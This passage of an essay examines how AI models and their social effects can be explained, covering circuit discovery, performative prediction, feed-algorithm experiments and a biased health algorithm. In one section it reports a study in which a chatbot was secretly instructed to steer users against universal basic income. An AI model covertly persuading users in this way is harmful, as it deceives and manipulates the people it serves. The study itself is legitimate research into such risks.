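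Some results pass this test. The same researchers repeated an earlier study in which a probe read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activity. The lists of numbers that represent each word before any layer has processed them already accounted for about 45% of the variation in position. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. In the trained model the figure rose slightly, and by the last layers it was clearly higher than in the random copies. The model had learned something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

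The addition case is stronger evidence than a probe that does better than chance, because nobody would expect a random network to answer 98 when someone suppresses a feature for numbers ending in 6. But even good interventions may not solve a deeper problem.

### Several circuits that fit the same evidence

Non-identifiability means that several explanations fit the available evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates it with a tiny network, which could be part of the lender's model. Units A and B both switch on when an applicant lives in a certain postcode, and the model refuses an applicant if at least one of them is on.

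Suppose a model contains two identical units, A and B, and either one alone is enough to produce all its decisions. One researcher removes B, sees that every decision stays the same, and reports that A is the mechanism, while another removes A and reports B. A circuit containing both units also reproduces every decision. Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits, which would rule out the circuit with both units, but no measure of simplicity can decide between A and B because they are identical.

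Further experiments can show which circuit is correct. If someone forces A on for an applicant from another postcode, the model refuses that applicant. If the circuit contained only B, the model would have accepted the applicant, so that circuit is wrong. Forcing B on rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidate circuits, and a backup route may operate only on certain inputs.

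Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show that this problem also arises beyond toy examples. They applied common circuit-finding methods to GPT-2 and two versions of Llama, a more recent model from Meta, using simple tasks such as choosing a verb that agrees with a noun. They drew 100 new samples from the same data and varied the settings. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that occur in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 50 in common, would score 50/150, or one third.

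Small changes in the data or the settings often led to very different circuits, partly because a component's importance varies greatly between sentences, even sentences of the same kind. The methods average each component's importance across sentences and keep only the components above a cut-off, so a slight change in the averages can replace many components at once.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers state which behaviour they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure the fit. They should then report every explanation that fits well enough, with its uncertainty, instead of presenting one as *the* mechanism. Researchers can still believe that a network really runs a particular algorithm, but they need evidence that singles that algorithm out.

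The ambiguity may not matter to the plumber, since her postcode caused the refusal whether the model uses A, B or both. But it matters to an engineer who wants to stop the model using postcodes, because removing A alone would change nothing.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Even if researchers agree on what to look for, finding it may take too much computation. Suppose a network's output stays on only if several requirements are all met, and each requirement is met if at least one of certain units is active. The smallest circuit that keeps the output on then contains the smallest set of units that meets every requirement. Finding that set is the set cover problem, which also arises when an employer wants to hire as few interpreters as possible to cover a list of languages.

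With 40 units there are already about a trillion possible sets. Any method that always finds the smallest circuit would also solve set cover, which is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time method for set cover would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. (Polynomial time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.) So if P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can always find the smallest circuit in polynomial time.

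In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed many versions of the search and found that many are intractable in this sense. Looking only for small circuits often doesn't help. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 units from 1,000, and for several versions they showed that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general unless two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are equal. They also found more modest versions that a computer can solve efficiently.

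These results depend on different assumptions, and a common one was recently refuted. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, and theorists used it to argue that the worst cases of many other problems do too. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Any claim that finding circuits must take exponential time has lost its support if it relied on this hypothesis. Results that assume only that P differs from NP still stand, since that question is open. Whether FPT differs from W[1] is also open, but the case that they differ is now weaker because it no longer has the hypothesis to support it.

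These hardness results concern the worst cases. Trained networks may be much easier to analyze, and researchers rarely need the smallest circuit. For set cover, repeatedly adding the unit that meets the most remaining requirements usually gives a fairly small set. The hardness results are a good reason not to expect one method to work on every network, but they don't show that any particular network can't be explained.

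### Whether people could understand what a network has learned

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful about explaining models by their inner workings. They think a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the steps that lead from input to output. An account is faithful if its intermediate steps, as well as its final answers, match the network's. The school method of addition is not a faithful account of how Haiku adds, because it gives the same answers by different steps.

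They argue that a network that generalises to new examples must have picked up regularities in its data, and that anything regular has a description shorter than a list of all the cases. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace a long record of where a pendulum was at each moment. They conclude that a network that generalises has a structure for researchers to find, though one that has only memorised its examples may not.

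They also propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn. They say mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true.

The first part of the argument is more convincing than the conjecture. People can't necessarily understand a description just because it is short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a compressed computer file doesn't obviously give more understanding than the original. A network could also replace a trillion examples with ten million regularities, which would still be far too many for anyone to learn.

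The two-route account of addition takes a few sentences and helps us predict what happens when someone interferes with one of the routes. But Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features that were prominent in two-digit addition in their smaller model alone. Whether people can understand how the model adds depends on how much detail they want. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a version of this point, since they hold that one can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision. If we may choose a coarse enough level, however, the principle becomes much easier to satisfy and less useful to someone who needs to rule out rare failures.

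The features themselves may also not make sense to people. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no words, and say that researchers have hardly explored these. Fazi makes the stronger claim that people could not form a network's abstractions at all, but there is some evidence against it. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Lisa Schut and others (2023) in which chess grandmasters improved after studying concepts that researchers had extracted from a network. People can therefore learn at least some of what a network has learned beyond human knowledge, though grandmasters are much better than most people at learning chess.

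The principle may hold for some behaviours and fail for others. A reasonable test would be to choose behaviours at random, rather than those that turned out well, and count how often people can use the resulting explanations to predict what a network does in new cases. The figure of about a quarter is the closest we have to such a count, but it measures the researchers' own satisfaction with one method from 2025.

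### Whether anything less can explain the whole model

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have no good alternative to studying a model's inner workings. They describe most work on explainable AI as "divide and conquer", in which researchers develop one method for one kind of user in one situation, such as LIME for comparing classifiers or counterfactuals for rejected applicants. Kästner and Crook think these methods can be useful, but they argue that even a large collection of their results would not show how a network works as a whole, which people need to know to anticipate what it will do in untested situations.

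They recommend treating a complex network as biologists treat an organism. Researchers should divide its behaviour into simpler functions, find the parts that carry them out, interfere with those parts, then work out how the parts fit together. This takes many people sharing tools and results over a long time.

CLIP, a network that matches images with text, provides an example of what other methods miss. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap could highlight the label, but would not explain why it affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other objects.

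The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw. Anyone who thought of trying a label could have discovered the mistake without looking inside the model, and predicted it for other objects after a few trials. Looking inside helps most when nobody has thought of the right trial. Understanding a small part of the network was also enough for the researchers to explain CLIP's mistake.

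The argument for looking inside a model is stronger when someone wants to know that it will *never* do a certain thing. Barez and colleagues point out that tests can confirm that a model has an ability but can't confirm that it lacks one. A complete account of the model's mechanism could in principle confirm this lack. But current accounts are incomplete, and the part they leave out might contain the ability in question.

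The lender has an easier task than the makers of a large language model, because its model uses a form with only a few dozen entries. If a readable model predicts repayments just as well, the lender can use that one, and nobody has to reverse-engineer anything. If the lender keeps its network, mechanistic study could help the journalist. Researchers could look for features that are active for self-employed applicants, suppress them, and count how many refusals turn into approvals across several thousand applications. They would also have to check whether other features lead to the same refusals, since income that varies from month to month may give the network much the same information.

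By "the system as a whole", Kästner and Crook mean the trained network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that people usually deal with a network as part of something larger, and that studying each participant separately may not explain how a marketplace behaves. A complete account of the lender's network would not cover the clerk or the second lender across the street.

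## What it takes to explain a social effect

A model's social effect depends on how people respond to its outputs and on what would have happened without those outputs, and neither is part of the model. A lender could replace its neural network with a simple rule, and the housing minister might still not know why home ownership fell. Researchers can also show that a system changed people's opinions without seeing its weights.

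### A forecast that makes itself true

Imagine a lender that charges all its borrowers the same low interest rate, and 5% of them default. It then starts to forecast the default rate and raises its interest to match the forecast. Higher interest makes loans harder to repay, and in this town the result is

actual default rate = 5% + ½ × forecast.

The first forecast comes from the old records, so it is 5%. The lender raises its interest accordingly, and 7.5% of borrowers default. After each round it retrains the model on the latest borrowers:

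| Round | Forecast | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 8.75% |
| 3 | 8.75% | 9.4% |
| after many rounds | 10% | 10% |

Each retraining halves the distance between the forecast and 10%. At 10% the forecast comes true, because 5% plus half of 10% is 10%. Further retraining then changes nothing. Half of the final default rate comes from the forecasting.

This model is a single number, so no model could be easier to read. It would also pass any test on new borrowers. But nobody could tell from the number or the lender's latest records that the forecasts caused half of the defaults. A lender in a poorer town, where 10% of borrowers default whatever interest they pay, would end up with the same model.

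Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome that it predicts. One of their examples is a bank that charges a risky applicant more and thereby makes the applicant riskier. Ordinary theory assumes that a model's examples come from a fixed distribution, meaning a fixed pattern of how often each kind of case occurs. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the weights, and D(θ) for the distribution that arises when the lender uses them, retraining follows the rule

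θₜ₊₁ = the weights with the lowest expected loss on D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining produces the same model, as it does at 10%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes a sufficiently small change in the data. In the example, convergence only requires that the coefficient in the formula, here ½, be less than 1. If each point of forecast added 1.2 points of defaults, every retraining would push the forecast higher, until the lender expected everyone to default.

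A stable model does not necessarily have the smallest errors. At the stable forecast of 10%, the average squared error is 0.09. If the lender forecast 0% and kept its interest low, 5% of borrowers would default and the average squared error would be 0.05. The error would be smaller even though the forecast was wrong, because outcomes are easier to predict when defaults are rare. Retraining would never lead the lender to this forecast, because each round fits the model to the latest borrowers' outcomes without accounting for how the forecast affects them.

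A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a patient who will probably develop a disease. If the warning comes early enough, a doctor may be able to prevent the disease, and the prediction will then look like a mistake in the records even though it was useful.

Later work has extended the theory. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), when people respond strongly to predictions, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. The paper also connects stability to low regret, which means doing almost as well over time as the best fixed model would have. This connection holds however people respond. A review that shares its main title with the original paper, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes convergence results for several firms that retrain at once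 and for generative models trained partly on their own output. These results concern whether forecasts and outcomes come to agree, and don't measure how much of the outcome a lender's forecasts caused.

The lender could measure how its forecasts affect defaults without examining the model. It would charge a randomly chosen group the interest rate that goes with a 5% default forecast and everyone else the rate that goes with a 10% forecast. If 7.5% of the first group and 10% of the others default, each percentage point of forecast adds half a percentage point to the default rate. To conclude that forecasting causes half of all defaults, the lender must also assume that the same relation holds for forecasts below 5%, or test a lower interest rate.

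### Switching a feed on and off

Researchers have studied social media through randomised experiments, in which chance decides who uses a system. Users and non-users should then otherwise differ only by chance. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the system caused the difference, regardless of how it works internally.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the usual feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. This substantially changed how much political content people saw, and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

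In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that feed algorithms have no political influence. Switching an algorithm off may have no effect even if switching it on had one, because its influence may last. They also mention concerns about studies that depend on a platform's cooperation, and warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers.

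The researchers ran their own experiment in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. X let its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which also includes posts from accounts they don't follow. The researchers paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in either direction. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who didn't.

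| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Chance could easily account for all the differences in the last column, but probably not for those in the middle one. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, so a typical person who switched was more conservative than about 55% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

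To find out how this happened, the researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3%. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched to the algorithmic feed also started following more conservative activists. They would still see those activists' posts in a chronological feed, which could explain why switching the algorithm off made no difference on X, and perhaps why it made none on Facebook.

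This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect. People who had chosen the chronological feed might have been easier to influence for reasons nobody measured, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

Another experiment on X, during the 2024 presidential campaign, reordered posts instead of replacing the whole feed. Gauthier and colleagues describe how independent researchers used a browser extension to move posts up or down if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. This changed people's affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Because the researchers chose which posts to move, they had a better idea of what in the feed caused the change.

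X had published source code a few months before the 2023 experiment, but the researchers compared feeds to learn what the algorithm promoted and compared people to learn how it affected opinions.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Chatbots can argue directly with their users, and they are very persuasive in survey experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in such experiments, people talk about politics with a chatbot because researchers ask them to.

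Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, wanted to know what would happen in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people were ready for the experiment, and chance assigned each of them to one of three conditions for the next eight weeks:

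- an ordinary chatbot;
- a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

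The researchers then tried to find out why the covert effect was so small. The chatbot could evidently persuade people, since in a separate experiment with the same two language models, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

A better explanation is that the subject rarely came up. It appeared in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected people only through those arguments, we can estimate its effect on the people it reached by dividing 0.034 by 0.51, which gives about 0.07. This is still only a fifth of the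 effect of the open conversation.

So rarity can't be the whole explanation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations and 212 in open ones. Their explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not vary the length of the remarks alone, so it remains a hypothesis.

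A company could train a model to be more persuasive or to bring up politics more often. Users might well notice, since even these restrained arguments made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it. But the researchers chose an issue on which they expected opinions to change easily, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, though they note that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

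### What an experiment leaves open

None of these experiments explains why the system behaved as it did. X's algorithm favours conservative posts, perhaps because it promotes whatever attracts attention. The posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average. Elon Musk's preferences might also play a part, but an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company. To choose between these explanations, researchers would probably need to know how X trains its model and what it rewards.

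The results may not apply to other periods or platforms either. X's algorithm and the news can both change from one month to the next. The effect in 2023 seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, so the same algorithm might have a different effect on a platform with different users. An average effect of zero could also hide opposite effects on different people.

These experiments also change the system for a few thousand people while millions of others carry on as before, so they can miss effects that appear only when a change is widespread. If a platform switched everyone to a new feed, for example, politicians and journalists might start writing different posts to suit it. The lender could approve a random selection of applicants near the cut-off and follow them for ten years. That would show what a mortgage does for a family, but not what happens to rents and house prices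 when a lender turns away most of the self-employed people in a town. To study that, the minister would have to compare whole towns, and there may be few that are similar enough.

### Grading on a curve

The institutions around a model may be part of the missing explanation. In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that some outputs need a socio-structural explanation, one based on the institutions and social conditions in which people build and use the model. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel.

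A teacher announces in advance that a class of 50 will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. She got it because her exam was the best and because the teacher had decided to give only one A. The originality and thoughtfulness of her exam are not enough to explain her grade, since ten other students could have written exams like that and received Bs.

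We can separate these two causes by asking about different contrasts. Mary got the A rather than her neighbour because she wrote a better exam. But only one person got an A, rather than ten, because of the grading rule. Nothing about Mary or her exam is relevant to that second fact, since there would still have been one A even if every student had worked twice as hard.

The same thing can happen with advice to loan applicants. Suppose the lender has enough money for 100 mortgages a year and sets its cut-off to approve that many. It can truthfully tell the plumber that a larger deposit would have put her above the cut-off. But if all the rejected applicants save larger deposits, the cut-off rises and the lender still approves 100 people. Even if every letter is true of the person who received it, it would be wrong to conclude from the letters that larger deposits would give the town more homeowners.

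Smart and Kasirzadeh also imagine a hiring model that subtracts 0.1 from a candidate's score for each year of a career gap. Among the applicants, 40% of women have gaps averaging two and a half years, and 10% of men have gaps averaging one year. The model therefore takes an average of 0.1 from women's scores and 0.01 from men's, although it applies the same rule to everyone. Someone reading the model would see the penalty immediately, but would need to know who takes time off to raise children to explain the tenfold difference.

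Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations aren't always useful, and that producing good ones takes expertise that many engineers lack. Such explanations can also be too easy to give, because someone can attribute almost any inequality to "social structure" without saying which part of the structure produced it or how we could tell. In Smart and Kasirzadeh's main example, researchers did have evidence for the explanation.

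### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so many health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose the patients. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large teaching hospital, along with the patients' medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

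At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

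The algorithm was trained to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, without using race as an input. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

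Obermeyer and colleagues tested this explanation by training three models of their own. The models had the same kind of inputs, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|
| total cost | 14.1% |
| cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% |

Changing the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict, thus nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those with the highest scores. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and also found the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

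Doctors could have corrected the scores, but their decisions changed the share of Black patients enrolled only a little. That share was 19.2%. It would have been 18.3% if the hospital had ignored the doctors' judgement and enrolled the same number of patients at random from each score level, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level.

Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that a method for explaining models would probably have identified past costs as an important input, which is true but doesn't reveal what was wrong. Understanding the bias requires knowing that Black Americans often receive less care for the same illness, which Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute to a long history of exclusion and underinvestment.

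Their explanation also needs the choice of label. When the researchers changed the label, most of the bias disappeared, even though American society was as unequal as before. The algorithm was biased, when another in the same hospital would have been much less so, because it predicted cost. Predicting cost disadvantaged Black patients rather than White ones because spending was unequal. The reasons for the unequal spending are less certain. Obermeyer and colleagues mention poverty, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices, and cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors, but their data could not show how much each contributed.

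The study measured whom the algorithm selected, so it doesn't show how many people became sicker as a result. The case is also unusual because the researchers knew what the algorithm had learned to predict. They note that outsiders without access to an algorithm's training data and objective usually have to guess how a disparity arises. Here the crucial facts were in the training instructions and the patients' records, and a firm can keep both secret even when its model is easy to read.

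### Evidence that connects a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues more generally that when scientists use a model to understand something outside it, such as a disease or a city, the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence that what the model picks out also operates in the world.

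Even a very simple model can fail to explain a social effect. In the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had fewer than 30% of its own type among its neighbours. After enough moves, the board was segregated, although the rule let a coin stay where it was even if most of its neighbours were of the other type. Anyone can follow every step, and the model shows how mild preferences *could* segregate a city. It can't show that they did so in any actual city, where the cause might have been discrimination by banks and landlords. To test that, researchers had to study where people wanted to live, and about 20 years later they found some limited evidence for Schelling's mechanism.

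Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque but have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

One neural network recognises skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network's results fit into existing knowledge and can help explain why a patient should have a biopsy.

A network called Deep Patient learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 diseases. It predicted schizophrenia surprisingly well but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests was of little use in predicting who would develop it. This suggests that the network's predictions were partly based on doctors' decisions instead of the diseases. Researchers can use the network to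 decide where to look, but they need further studies to learn why anyone becomes ill.

The third network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of a gay person and five of a straight person, it could tell which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network could also use grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, and other research gives little support to the theory. The network's accuracy is therefore no reason to believe it has found a cause.

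The comparison shows convincingly that equally opaque models can differ in how much we learn from them. Sullivan's further claim, that we don't need better insight into a model to understand the phenomenon it models, seems too strong. It assumes that we have a rough idea of what the model responds to. Sullivan relies on heatmaps for that idea, but some heatmaps barely change when a network loses everything it has learned.

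On Beisbart's account, understanding a result means being able to say how it would change under different conditions, so a doctor who receives only the skin network's verdict doesn't understand much. Most of the understanding in that example comes from dermatology, and doctors would have it without the network. If the network relies on a previously unknown sign of cancer, somebody must identify the sign before anyone can test whether it matters. Opacity can therefore make it harder to collect the evidence that Sullivan asks for.

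Sullivan is concerned with what we can learn about the world from a model, but to explain a social effect, we need evidence about what changed because people used the model.

The lender's label may help explain the fall in home ownership. If the lender labels a loan as a default whenever a payment is more than 30 days late, self-employed people who sometimes pay late because their clients do will look like bad risks, even if they eventually repay everything. The journalist could discover this by reading one line of the lender's instructions for preparing its data. The lender could then retrain the model with a different definition of default and count how many more self-employed applicants it would accept.

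## The argument that social effects can exceed human explanation

Researchers learned a good deal about the hospital's algorithm and the feed on X without tracing the internal steps of either. Schliesser expects this kind of inquiry to become harder as organisations build large language models into their daily work. He worries less about the models than about the institutions that use them, and about whether the people in charge can still learn from their mistakes.

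### From an opaque model to an unexplained effect

Schliesser develops these ideas over several blog posts and doesn't number any premises. The following is a reconstruction, mainly from Schliesser's post of March 2026 and another of June 2026:

1. Nobody responsible for a system can follow the model's steps in time to act.
2. Some of the system's social effects depend on those steps.
3. The use of such models removes checkable steps from institutions, and the bodies that people set up to watch over them add opacity of their own.
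4. After a failure, investigators often cannot trace the cause.
5. Therefore, the people responsible cannot explain some social effects well enough to prevent their return.

Suppose a lender buys a language model that reads an applicant's letters and bank statements and writes a one-page summary for the loan officer. Three clerks used to do this with a form, and each initialed the figures they entered. The lender now drops the form and keeps one clerk. Two years later, a charity notices that the lender refuses recently widowed applicants unusually often. The manager finds the phrase "unstable income" in many of the summaries, but she can't tell what in the letters prompted it. Engineers would need months to look for the cause inside the model, and the supplier has since replaced it twice. The clerks who knew why the old form asked about bereavement have left.

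The argument needs its third premise because the lender is in trouble for having reorganised its work around the model and lost other ways of finding out what happened. Without that premise, the example would only describe a bad piece of software.

The conclusion is also limited to the people who have to act, so a historian's explanation of the refusals 20 years later would not refute it. Because the lender could stop the refusals without explaining them, by switching the model off, the conclusion is only interesting if we take it to be about preventing a repeat while the system stays in use.

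Schliesser sets aside the question of whether the opacity is merely practical or has a deeper source. He thinks language models intensify an old problem of government rather than create a new kind of problem. In an earlier version of his June post, he described the difficulty of learning from failures as a new kind of externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders. In the later version, he calls it a familiar one.

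### How governments came to manage ignorance

Schliesser's history of the problem begins in the eighteenth century. Rousseau opens his 1755 *Discourse on Political Economy* (in *The Social Contract and Other Later Political Writings*) by explaining that "economy" first meant the government of a household and later also the government of the state. A king can't see a whole nation the way the head of a household can see most of what goes on in it.

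Schliesser calls the king's ignorance first-order opacity. Officials reduce it, but the king can't see everything they do, which is second-order opacity. He can send inspectors to watch the officials, or order a census to make the population easier to survey. But inspectors can take bribes and census-takers can miscount, so these remedies create third-order opacity.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe how China's leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth because they can't see what the officials are doing. The officials learned to manipulate the figures, and the leaders had to look for more reliable ones.

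Supervision can still be well worth having. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 clerks, and each supervisor watches ten people. The ministry needs 1,000 supervisors, 100 people to watch them, ten to watch those, and a minister, who together add only about 11% to the staff. A clerk's report changes hands four times on its way to the minister. If each handover preserves 90% of what matters, the minister receives about 66% of it. This is far more than the minister could learn alone, but the missing third may include evidence of a scandal. The third premise therefore requires only that supervision leave gaps of its own, not that it do more harm than good.

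Opacity also arises where nobody is governing. In *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining*, Schliesser finds two kinds of division of labour in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In the first, the work happens in one place, such as a pin factory, where the owner can watch at least part of it. In the second, the work is spread across many trades and nobody sees all of it. Shepherds, dyers, sailors and many others contribute to a labourer's woollen coat, and Smith wrote that the number of people involved in providing such ordinary comforts "exceeds all computation".

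Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines in the nineteenth century, was impressed by a counterexample, the surveyable work of Prony's human computers. He modeled his machines on it, which, according to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, helps explain why opacity was not a central concern in the early history of computing. Schliesser thinks neither Smith nor Babbage got it quite right, because whether people can survey a process depends less on how widely the work is spread than on whether keeping it surveyable is worthwhile.

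Schliesser notes that Adam Smith opens *The Wealth of Nations* by crediting the division of labour with improving people's "skill, dexterity, and judgment", but mentions only dexterity and saved time when he discusses specialisation in science. Schliesser suspects that Smith saw a danger in specialisation. Specialists produce more knowledge in total, but each of them, including those who advise governments, understands less of what the others do. If so, the growth of expertise makes it harder to find anyone with the judgement to oversee the whole.

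When an organisation adopts a language model, it replaces steps that people could check and then tends to redesign other work to suit the model. Many of the old steps, like the initials on the lender's form, were there to control opacity. Schliesser therefore expects more monitoring and more disputes, which will bring further opacity. He calls this cycle "the recursive Humphreys engine" and thinks it also explains why judges have been so critical of mistakes by language models. One of a court's main jobs is to settle contested facts, such as which property deed is valid, so these mistakes damage an institution that people rely on to correct other mistakes.

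The cycle has limits, including diminishing returns and political priorities, which Schliesser mentions. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the much stronger claim that AI systems are likely to destroy civic institutions by eroding expertise, cutting short decision-making and isolating people from one another. The third premise could be true even if institutions survive and mostly work well.

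Schliesser offers a history and a prediction but no measurements, and the prediction could be wrong. A reader of an earlier version pointed out that state databases were already hard to survey in the 1990s, and guessed that language models would make them much easier to understand. Both effects could occur in the same office. The lender's manager might search 20 years of letters in a minute, yet find each new summary harder to check. Someone could compare the two effects by choosing decisions at random from before and after the lender adopted the model, and counting how many from each period an auditor can reconstruct from the files.

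### Patterns that appear only when the simulation runs

Humphreys suggests another route to the conclusion, although he was writing about science, not society. In an agent-based simulation, a program gives many simulated individuals their own rules and lets them interact. Overall patterns often emerge that appear only when someone runs the simulation. People need new terms to describe these patterns and can't follow in detail how the rules produced them. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this weak emergence.

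A traffic jam is a simple example. Each driver moves off shortly after the car in front, while new cars arrive at the back, so the jam travels backwards even though every car in it travels forwards. No driver follows a rule about jams, and a list of every car's position would not mention jams. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who made the same point about a glass of water. A computer that tracked every molecule would produce a mountain of tape in which it would be hard to recognise turbulence or temperature.

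If many interacting models change a town in this way, someone could understand each model perfectly and still miss the social effect. But this also suggests that explaining how each model works would not help much. To explain a traffic jam, we need the concept of a jam, not more facts about engines. And a pattern that nobody could have predicted without running the simulation may be easy to explain afterwards, like the segregation on Schelling's checkerboard. Emergence supports the argument only where nobody has found the right concept for the pattern, or where the explanation depends on details that nobody can follow.

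### Answers without theories

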